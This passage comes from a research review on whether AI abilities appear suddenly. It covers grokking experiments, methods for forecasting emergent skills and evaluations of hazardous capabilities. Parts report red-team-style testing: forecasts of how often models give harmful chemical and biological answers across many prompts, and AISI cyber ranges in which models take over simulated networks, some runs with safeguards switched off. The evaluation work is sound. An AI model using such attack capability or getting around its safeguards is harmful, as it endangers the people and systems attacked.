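Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence for bimodality. The next flag, inaccessibility, requires that learners cannot settle between the clusters. The evidence from grokking is mostly against this. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained 200 networks on modular addition, with training sets chosen to make memorising and generalising about equally favourable. At least six networks ended at a middling test accuracy. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions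 of epochs before moving on, including one that remained at about 55% for 10 million. Varma and colleagues suspect that many of these networks would have generalised fully with more training, so they may have been improving very slowly rather than settled. Even so, the time they spent at middling accuracy suggests that learners can occupy the region between the clusters.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) also reports mixed results. In some settings, two or four of five seeds grokked. In neighbouring settings none did, although test accuracy reached between 46% and 89%.

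### Hysteresis

Varma's team also came close to a proper test of hysteresis, but did not shrink and then enlarge the training set for a single network. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples. Networks trained first on all 12,769 examples and then on a smaller set fell to that level only when the smaller set had between 800 and 1,000 examples. Between those sizes and 2,000, a network's performance depended on its training history, as the cusp model predicts. However, slow learning could produce the same gap if the networks trained from scratch had not finished learning.

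Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, found hysteresis and bimodality together. They trained very small networks on a simple numerical task while gradually increasing a penalty on large parameters. Networks that had already learned the task kept it at penalties under which many new networks failed to learn it. Near the boundary between success and failure, some new networks learned the task and others collapsed to a useless state. This is probably the clearest match to the cusp model in any neural network, but the main networks had only 15 units in each hidden layer, and Ersoy and Wiesner did not lower the penalty again after raising it.

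One test used a language model of substantial size. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained copies of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to prefer some answers over others. A setting called β controls how this training weighs the preferences. One group trained for 200 steps at a β of 0.01, and another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. Both groups finished at the same β, but the first scored +0.29 on a measure of logic and the second −0.12. A positive score means that the model favours the right answers. The first group scored higher for all five seeds.

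Pollanen calls this hysteresis, but the second group also had twice as much training. A third group trained for 400 steps at 0.01 would have shown whether the path or the extra training caused the damage. The measure of logic uses only three questions.

A network can fail to return to its starting point without showing hysteresis in a skill. *Cyclic perturbations encode memories in trained neural networks without loss of performance* (2026) describes a trained digit recogniser that was swept up and down. Its parameters retained a trace of the sweep, but it performed as well as before. A test of hysteresis in a skill therefore has to compare scores as well as parameters.

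### Divergence, variance and slow recovery

Zhao's grammar models may show divergence, with depth splitting similar learners into high and low performers. Depth also mattered in Ersoy and Wiesner's experiments, where networks with one hidden layer lost the ability to do the task gradually and those with two lost it in a jump. Neither team set out to test for divergence, and deeper networks differ from shallow ones in ways besides depth.

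Reports of anomalous variance are harder to interpret. Pollanen found that scores varied most between seeds near the setting where Mistral's logic score changed sign. But if copies either succeed or fail, their scores vary most when about half succeed, as children's scores on pass/fail items do. Seed differences alone may also explain most of the sign changes, since two runs at the same setting would typically differ by about 0.18. The first change, from −0.23 to +0.16, was about twice that size and is harder to attribute to chance, but the later ones were 0.22 or less. The other two models in the study, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B, showed no such change in their logic scores.

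Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for unusual variation while training a 3.6-million-parameter model on Shakespeare. The spread of word counts shifted abruptly as the output changed from fragments to real words, while the loss curve looked smooth. The result comes from one small model, and it concerns the variety of words the model produces rather than unsteady performance on a task.

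The last two flags are that, near a transition, a small disturbance should have a large effect and recovery from it should be slow. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) estimates sensitivity indirectly, from cascades in the gradients that determine how training adjusts the parameters. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) finds critical slowing down in a simple classifier. At one critical setting, the memorising and generalising solutions exchange stability, and near that setting training can stay almost indefinitely at a solution that is not quite stable. The paper only conjectures that grokking in other networks works this way.

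*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes a sharp rise in the curvature of the loss landscape 600 to 1,600 steps before a network generalises, whereas the cusp model predicts that a valley flattens. The rise may also be of limited use as a warning, because *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports that its size could be used only in retrospect to separate tasks that grokked from tasks that did not.

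More direct tests are possible for all eight flags, because researchers can copy a network, disturb it and retrain it as often as they like:

| Flag | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Save checkpoints every few steps around the rise, and score the probability of the right answer |
| Bimodality | Train many copies until they stop improving, then train the failures for much longer |
| Inaccessibility | Choose a setting at which half the copies succeed, and check whether any settle in between |
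| Hysteresis | Shrink and then enlarge one network's training set, at several speeds; a gap due only to slow learning should close at low speed |
| Divergence | Vary depth and training data together, and check whether the clusters move apart as depth increases |
| Anomalous variance | Continue training several times from each checkpoint with the data in a different order, and compare the spread of scores with what the success rate alone would produce |
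| Divergence of linear response | Make an equally small random change to the parameters of each checkpoint, and measure the effect on the score |
| Critical slowing down | Make the same change, resume training, and time the recovery |

### From small copies to frontier models

All the evidence that copies split this way comes from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most of it from far smaller ones. The skills tested are elementary, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more sophisticated ones behave the same way. A complex skill may draw on many simpler ones. If each copy of a model had a different random half of 100 simpler skills, the copies' total scores would cluster around 50% and show no split.

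Public checkpoints of larger models show training in less detail. Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025), in *Triple Phase Transitions*, studied four models of about 7 billion parameters, with 18 to 28 checkpoints each. Three of the four had no public checkpoints from before the first billion tokens. Benchmark scores surged, stagnated and surged again, but with so few checkpoints the researchers could not tell a jump from a fairly quick climb. They also had only one run of each model, so they could not check whether another seed would have changed the timing.

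Developers of frontier models usually face the same limit, because a second training run would cost about as much as the first. If one in five copies of a design would acquire a hazardous skill, the single copy a developer trains will probably lack it. If the developer then trained the same design again with a new seed, the new model could have the skill despite being no larger.

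## Can a skill be predicted from models that do not yet have it?

A developer that wants to know whether its next model will have a hazardous skill can test only the models it already has. To forecast from them, it must assume that some quantity changes smoothly, even if the score on the skill does not. Researchers have tried six quantities: the score itself, success rates too small for ordinary tests to detect, the effect of extra training, general ability, component skills, and the speed of recovery from a disturbance. Most of the forecasts are extrapolations across model scale, and a few are across training time.

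### Extending the curve from smaller models

The simplest method is to plot scores against model size or loss and extend the curve. The best-known success appears in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI used models trained with about a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to forecast how well it would do on a set of coding problems. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* points out that OpenAI did not disclose its method and acknowledged that it could not predict some other abilities.

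The smaller models could already solve some of those coding problems. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes that case from the one that matters for a new hazard, in which every existing model scores at chance. Extending that flat curve only predicts that larger models will score at chance too.

Even when small models show some ability, it is often hard to extrapolate their scores to larger models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them (39%), scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against an exponential function of the loss. The other 28 showed five irregular patterns, only one of which, late breakthroughs, involved a jump. In the other four, scores got worse as loss fell, rose and fell, were very noisy, or had no trend.

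Whether scores followed a regular trend also depended on the experimental set-up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one research group's models but followed a clean curve in another's. On BoolQ, a reading test, one group found no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues advise researchers to check for a regular trend in their own models before relying on one.

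Predictions can also go wrong because they extend too far beyond the models they are based on. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that scaling laws fitted to small models held up across about one order of magnitude. Beyond that, small sampling errors grew, and estimates of the loss that very large models would approach varied wildly from sample to sample, even though each estimate used 128 training runs. Forecasts of how long a task AI agents will be able to complete by a given date also extend a curve, but over time instead of model size.

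### Measuring very small success rates

A model that scores zero on a test may still succeed occasionally. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. Zero successes in 100 independent trials are therefore consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, someone who can recognise a success would need about 33 attempts on average to get one. Lowering that upper limit to 0.03% takes 10,000 trials without a success, and the limit applies only to the model, prompts and tools tested.

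The infinite-resolution paper uses extra trials to find a trend among models that seem to score zero. Its method, PassUntil, repeats each question until the model succeeds, up to 100,000 times. If the first success comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000.

To extrapolate these rates, the paper assumes that the loss on each token of the right answer follows a scaling law. Multiplying the token probabilities gives

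success rate = e^(−*cN*^(−α)),

where *N* is the number of parameters, and *c* and α are positive constants fitted to the data. The researchers trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to forecast the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. They tried fitting one curve to the average score and, alternatively, a separate curve to each question, using the loss to help with questions that small models hardly ever solved.

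| Task | Real success rate | Relative error, one curve for the test | Relative error, a curve for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first series of models | 5.99% | +9% | −0.05% |
| Coding, second series of models | 4.28% | +21% | +3% |
| Questions about dates | 0.35% | +9% | +2% |
| Naming films from emojis | 0.26% | −9% | +19% |

The 0.05% error quoted in the paper's abstract is the best of the eight results. The target model was also close in scale to the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training data grew in proportion to model size, so the 2.4-billion-parameter target needed only about 2.6 times as much computing power.

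On five of eight tasks that involve unusual patterns, success rates rose faster with model size than the formula allows. A forecast from the small models would have been too low, which is a worrying kind of error. On the other three tasks, the smallest models failed so often that the researchers had too little data to tell whether the formula held.

Reasoning in several steps does not explain this acceleration. The paper proves that if every step follows the formula, the success rate for the whole task grows more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step limits it. The researchers suggest instead that a model may contain several circuits for the same task. A circuit that hardly works in small models but improves quickly with size could overtake the one that produced the early trend. This explanation fits the curves, but the researchers did not look for the circuits inside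 the models.

PassUntil also doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses swamp a success rate of 1 in 20,000.

### From a few attempts to many

Testers may also need to know how a finished model will perform when users give it far more attempts than the testers did. Suppose a model gets one try at each of 100 problems and solves one. It may have a 1% chance on every problem, or it may always solve that one problem and never the others. With 100 tries at each, it would solve about 63 problems in the first case and still only one in the second.

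In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) assume that success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves. They also make most of their attempts on the hardest problems, since easy ones provide little information about rare successes. With 10,000 attempts in total, their forecasts came closer than those of earlier methods to the rates measured with 10,000 attempts *per problem*.

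The result depends on the assumed shape. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that a fixed number of attempts at each problem cannot fully determine the success rate for a larger number of attempts, however many problems the test contains. Kazdan and colleagues' method also assumes that every attempt is independent, so it does not account for attackers who learn from their failures.

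Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, vary the prompts instead. For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, even if it almost always refuses. They then estimate the highest such probability across a much larger set of prompts. In their method, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of this highest probability by the same factor.

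Suppose the worst of 100 prompts works once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 works once in 100,000. The base-10 logarithms of these rates are −6 and −5, so a tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the logarithm by 5/6. Repeating that step gives a forecast of −4.17 for 10,000 prompts and −3.47 for 100,000. The last figure is about one success in 3,000 tries.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base versions. When they forecast from 900 samples to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all sample sizes, they report that 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten, and that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same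 forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

These forecasts are useful to a developer about to release a model to millions of people. But they rely on smoothness across prompts to one model and do not predict what a larger model will be able to do.

### Fine-tuning weaker models

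Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Snell and colleagues found that it makes a skill appear in weaker models, and that using more examples makes the skill appear in even weaker ones. To forecast when the skill will appear without fine-tuning, they measured this shift for different numbers of examples, then extrapolated back to the handful that a model normally sees in its prompt.

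They describe the score by

score = *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B*.

*B* is the score at chance, *E* is the loss at which the skill appears, and *A* is how quickly it improves afterwards. The curve has a corner at *E* but no vertical jump. A second formula describes how *E* changes with the number of examples *D*:

*E* = *k*(log *D*)^α + *C*,

where *k*, α and *C* are fitted constants. The method therefore allows an ability to be absent for a long time, as long as its point of appearance moves smoothly.

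Snell and colleagues fitted the formulas to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. They predicted *E* to within 0.1 on all four benchmarks. To find out how early this was possible, they removed the stronger checkpoints and compared the computing power behind the remaining ones with the amount at which the skill first appeared:

| Benchmark | Ratio of computing power |
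|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 4.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.9 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 2.3 |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 |

On school mathematics, one forecast just missed the 0.1 limit even though an earlier one had met it, so the ratios are somewhat noisy.

Snell and colleagues also forecast when Meta's Llama 2 models would begin to solve APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which even the 70-billion-parameter model scored only 0.16%. They estimated that the skill would appear at a loss about 0.15 below that model's, which corresponds to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 in loss would change the forecast size by a factor of two or more. They had no larger Llama 2 model to check the forecast against.

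Nobody knows whether fine-tuning helps a model learn a new skill faster or brings out one it already had. If it brings out an existing skill, the fine-tuned score is also better evidence of what the weaker model can do, just as a test with four sticks revealed an ability that a test with ten had hidden. To fine-tune a model on a hazardous skill, though, the developer would need solved examples, which may be scarce and dangerous to collect. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may help less with agents that have to combine many skills.

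### Inferring a general ability

Observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues proposed in 2024, require training no new models. An analyst infers a few general abilities from the scores of many existing models on many benchmarks, then relates the skill of interest to those abilities instead of to model size. This lets the analyst combine model families that differ in data and design.

The method assumes that a few abilities explain most of the differences between models, and that the new skill depends smoothly on those abilities. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites two analyses that support the first assumption. One found three broad abilities behind the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, and the other found eight behind the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. The difference suggests that which abilities an analysis finds depends partly on the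 models and tests it includes.

The method has more trouble if every model fails. Suppose a skill depends on a general ability *g* through an S-shaped curve:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(*g* − *m*))),

where *m* is the level of ability at which a model succeeds half the time. The best existing model has a *g* of 4 and fails all 100 trials. By the 3/*n* rule, its success rate could be as high as 3%, so *m* is at least 5.7. It could also be 10 or 50. The failures tell the analyst roughly how soon the skill could arrive, but give no best guess. Even the lower limit depends on the steepness of the curve. If the 2 in the formula were a 4, *m* could be as low as 4.9, half as far from the best model. The analyst would have to borrow the steepness from other skills, because failures alone can't reveal it.

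*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a related method based on proxy tasks, simpler tests whose scores correlate with the target skill. The researchers who proposed it found emergent abilities harder to predict than other abilities, but not entirely unpredictable.

### Watching the components

If a complex task depends on several simpler skills, testers can measure those skills before any model can do the whole task. In the following invented example, a task has five components, a model must get all of them right, and success on one doesn't affect success on another:

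| Model | A | B | C | D | E | Average of the five | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 60% | 40% | 2% | 52% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 95% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 2% | 67% | 1% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 95% | 90% | 5% | 77% | 4% |
| 4 | 99% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 96% | 82% |

The whole task becomes possible only when the last component, E, is available. The average of the five components rises fairly steadily, but it doesn't show that E is still missing. A tester who looked at the components separately would know after model 3 that a single improvement could make the whole task possible. They still wouldn't know when E would improve, and a person or a piece of software might supply E before any model could.

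The more of a skill's components are missing, the less likely the next model is to have them all. If five are missing and each has an independent 50% chance of arriving with the next model, the chance that all five arrive is about 3%. If only one is missing, the chance is 50%.

Liu and colleagues tested whether models learn component skills before the composite skills that use them. They built 53 simple tasks, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form or writing a word in capitals, and 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They followed open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through roughly the first trillion tokens of training, using about 20 checkpoints per model. They counted a skill as present once accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

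In 54 of 76 comparisons (71%), the composite task emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 it emerged before one component, and in 3 it emerged before both. Those three all involved picking out the first letter of a word. Skills emerged in a similar order across models (average correlation 0.81), but the agreement dropped substantially when the researchers defined emergence relative to each model's own best score.

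This is decent evidence for the general order in which skills appear, but weaker evidence that components give advance warning of composites. "No earlier" includes composites that appeared at the same checkpoint as their components, which would give a tester no notice. The exceptions fit Minniti and colleagues' finding that networks sometimes learn a common composite task directly.

Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curves of composite tasks without using any scores on those tasks, relying on other tasks that produced similar activity inside the model. The average error ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points across models. When they used only the simple component tasks, the error rose from 11 to 24 points on average.

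The method fills in a missing curve more than it forecasts the future, because it predicts a task's score at each moment from other tasks' scores at the same moment. It also measures the model's internal activity on prompts the model answered correctly, so it requires a model that can already do the task. The researchers left out tasks whose scores hardly changed, which might have shown how often the method predicts a skill that never develops.

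### A precursor inside the model

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* makes its forecasts before the skill appears and checks them for false alarms. The skill is continuing a repeated pattern with induction heads, and the early sign is the attention head that marks each token with the one before it. The method predicts a separate date for each run to acquire the skill, whereas the formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts the same date for all runs with the same settings. This difference matters because copies of a model can acquire a skill at different times.

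The study trained 30 copies of a two-layer transformer on an artificial language. The copies acquired the skill between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the precursor appeared a median of 975 steps earlier. An alarm based on training loss ranked the copies as well as the precursor did but gave only 50 steps' notice. Forecast intervals 300 steps wide contained the step at which the skill appeared in all 15 copies set aside for testing. With the rule fixed in advance, the intervals were also correct for 10 of 10 copies of a wider model and 9 of 10 copies trained on a new language.

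However, the delay depends on the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.3 times as long, so a fixed delay of 975 steps was the wrong rule. A proportional rule worked better, with the skill arriving at about 1.19 times the step at which the precursor appears. This rule was right for all five runs at a learning rate the study had not used before.

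The study also included blocked runs, in which the skill could not develop. In one artificial language, the precursor was useful on its own, and it set off a false alarm in all 10 blocked runs. Requiring an early improvement in the model's output as well as the precursor removed the false alarms and gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice. A component can therefore be necessary for a skill without being a sign that the skill will develop. The method also requires researchers to know the mechanism behind the skill, which they do for induction but not for most complex skills.

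### Slow recovery as a warning

Some systems give a sign that they are near a transition even if nobody knows the mechanism. In the cusp model, the time a learner needs to recover from a small disturbance is the reciprocal of 3*X*² − *a*, the strength of the pull back to its stable level. With *a* at 3, this time grows without limit as *b* approaches 2, where the lower level disappears:

| *b* | Lower stable level *X* | Strength of the pull back | Recovery time |
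|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.73 | 6.0 | 0.17 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 1.9 | −1.18 | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| 1.99 | −1.06 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | no limit |

This is called critical slowing down, and much of the warning it gives comes late. Halfway from *b* = 0 to the edge, recovery takes only 1.5 times as long as at *b* = 0, but at *b* = 1.99 it takes 17 times as long.

Ecologists have found the effect in the field. *Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation* (van Belzen, van de Koppel and colleagues, 2017) examines marshes that can turn into bare mud when seawater covers them for too long. Decades of aerial photographs of two Dutch marshes showed that damaged vegetation recovered more slowly in places that were under water for longer. The researchers got the same result when they clipped plants at both sites and in an American marsh. *Evidence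 for 'critical slowing down' in seagrass* reports that seagrass in Mauritania recovered six times more slowly high on the shore, where it dries out more, than lower down.

Indirect signs were less reliable. Theory predicts that near collapse, vegetation varies more from place to place and neighbouring patches become more alike. These trends were significant at only one of the two Dutch marshes. The studies also compared places under different amounts of stress rather than forecasting when one would collapse.

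Slow recovery can't warn of a transition caused by noise. With *b* at 0, a shock of more than 1.73 pushes a learner from the lower stable level over the hilltop, even though the pull back to that level has not weakened from 6. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* simulated a system with the same critical points. It predicted no warning before a single large shock, and found no consistent warning when strong, constant noise caused the switch.

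Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, note that a system may tip without slowing down if conditions change faster than it can follow, and that warning signs can also precede changes that are not catastrophic. In nonbiological systems, the strength of the signs depends partly on how fast the transition comes, according to Clements and Ozgul (2016) in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*.

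For AI models, the method applies to training time. Van der Maas and Molenaar thought that some of the catastrophe flags might predict a child's transition, and that reaction times might reveal slow recovery, but they did not test this in their experiments.

Timing a network's recovery from a small push would be more direct, but this requires a stable state, and a long plateau in training need not be one. The two-layer network of Saxe and colleagues, for example, starts near an unstable level. With the settings used earlier, the effect of a small push towards the skill would double about every 35 passes through the data instead of fading, so there would be no recovery to time.

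## Have hazardous abilities arrived gradually or in jumps?

Several years of test results show how three abilities that could do serious harm have grown over calendar time. The ability to carry out long tasks without help has grown fairly steadily, with a possible jump in late 2024. Cyberattack skills grew steadily until early 2026, when two models went far beyond the trend. Biological knowledge seems to have grown gradually up to 2025, though the evidence is thinner.

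Each release is a separate learner, so these results can reveal jumps but not transitions. Later releases are needed to tell whether a release that beats the trend is a one-off step, after which growth continues at the old rate, or the start of faster growth.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty rather than the model's working time, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

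METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*)))

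Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs, β is the steepness of the curve, and *H* is the horizon. When *t* equals *H*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. For example, a hypothetical model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6 would have an 86% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 14% chance on a 16-hour one. Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes, much shorter than its 50% horizon.

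| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

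The first five estimates come from METR (2026), which re-tested older models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

The result for Opus 4.6 doesn't show a departure from the trend, even though its time horizon was more than twice that of a model released two and a half months earlier. METR had found that horizons since 2023 were doubling every 131 days. At that rate, the best model's horizon would have grown from 5.3 hours to about 8 over those two and a half months, which is well inside the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6.

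A second series supports this reading. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates horizons from a set of unusual machine-learning problems and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months. Opus 4.6 reached 37.7 hours, up from 30.6 for GPT-5.2 two months earlier, which is slightly less growth than the trend predicts.

The sharpest rise in that series came in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Its horizon was 6.2 hours, compared with 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet three months earlier, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Seven months after o1-preview, o4-mini had reached only 8.4 hours. A steep rise followed by slow growth fits a single jump better than a lasting increase in the rate of growth.

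### Has growth sped up?

METR first estimated, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its newest estimate, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That paper also found that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

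The November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. By January, METR had already measured doubling times of 109 days with its old tasks and 89 days with the enlarged set for models released since 2024. The November figure therefore continues the earlier pace and shows no sign of a new break.

The 27-hour horizon from November is hard to compare with the 12 hours from February because it comes from different, harder tasks. A doubling every 3.6 months would have given nearly 70 hours by November, but the shortfall may reflect the change in tasks rather than slower progress. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and one early GPT-4's fell from 8.5 to 3.6, although neither model had changed. The harder tasks also make the November result a poor test of either of Cotra's forecasts. In January 2026 she guessed that the best horizon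 at the end of the year would be 24 hours, which is close to the November result, but by March she expected more than 100.

Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

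METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides separate evidence of acceleration inside one company. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user replotted the published points and thought they fitted a jump at Anthropic's Mythos models followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR argues against explaining the acceleration by a jump alone. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

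More training does not reliably produce a jump either. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought much larger training runs might bring eight-hour time horizons by August 2025. Progress that year was somewhat faster than before, but he saw no very large jumps.

### A steady horizon and a sudden task

A smoothly rising horizon is an average over many tasks, and performance on single tasks can look quite different. METR first measured GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

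Suppose a test contains 30 tasks of about two hours each, and the next model's horizon is four hours instead of two. With β at 0.6, average success on these tasks rises from 50% to 65%. That gain could come entirely from four or five tasks that the old model never solved and the new one always solves. Horizons currently double in under four months, so a particular task could go from never solved to always solved between two releases while the overall trend stayed smooth. In McMurray's simulated vocabulary, individual words are likewise learned abruptly while the total grows smoothly.

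Models do go through a period of solving many tasks unreliably before they solve them reliably. Cotra counts 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and another ten only sometimes. Testers can miss this unreliable period if they make few attempts. Six failures in a row are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 39%.

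### Cyberattack skills

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models since November 2023, and its early results suggest gradual improvement. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025.

AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, using an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that the institute estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025, then revised it in February 2026 to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin.

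Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. If it was on the trend, a doubling every 4.7 months would put the horizon at roughly 40 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview instead succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that AISI estimates take an expert eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six.

This is the clearest departure from a trend in the three records. A single unusual earlier model can't explain it, because the previous doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out. Its size is uncertain because AISI had few of the longest tasks and little data on how long people take to do them. In May, AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

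The same model, Mythos Preview, hardly changed the trend on METR's broader software tasks. AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months without it and every 4.0 months with it. A jump in one hazardous skill may therefore barely show up in a more general measure.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over. AISI estimates that one of them, a 32-step attack on a company network called The Last Ones, would take a person 20 hours. The results come from AISI, as reported by The Decoder and by an online wiki, *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*:

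| Model | Average steps completed | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Best model of about August 2024 | under 2 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 attempts |

No model completed a full takeover until April 2026, but the number of steps completed rose more gradually. Two months earlier, Opus 4.6 had already completed half the attack on average and reached step 22 in its best run. The first row somewhat exaggerates the growth because the older model had less computing time, but Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps even with that smaller budget.

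The institute then built harder ranges. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on the hardest so far, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times out of 12. The speed of progress surprised AISI, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

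Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the contrast, unless GPT-5.6 Sol had very few attempts. The result is a jump on this test, but Zero Energy is a single task that a model either solves or fails, and results on such a task can change abruptly even when the underlying skills improve steadily. A count of full solutions also doesn't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to solving it.

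### Biological knowledge

Biology tests mostly measure what a model knows, which is only part of what a person would need to cause harm. One of the most demanding, the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025), has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities.

| Model | Release | Score |
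|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | June 2024 | 26.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | October 2024 | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 37.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |

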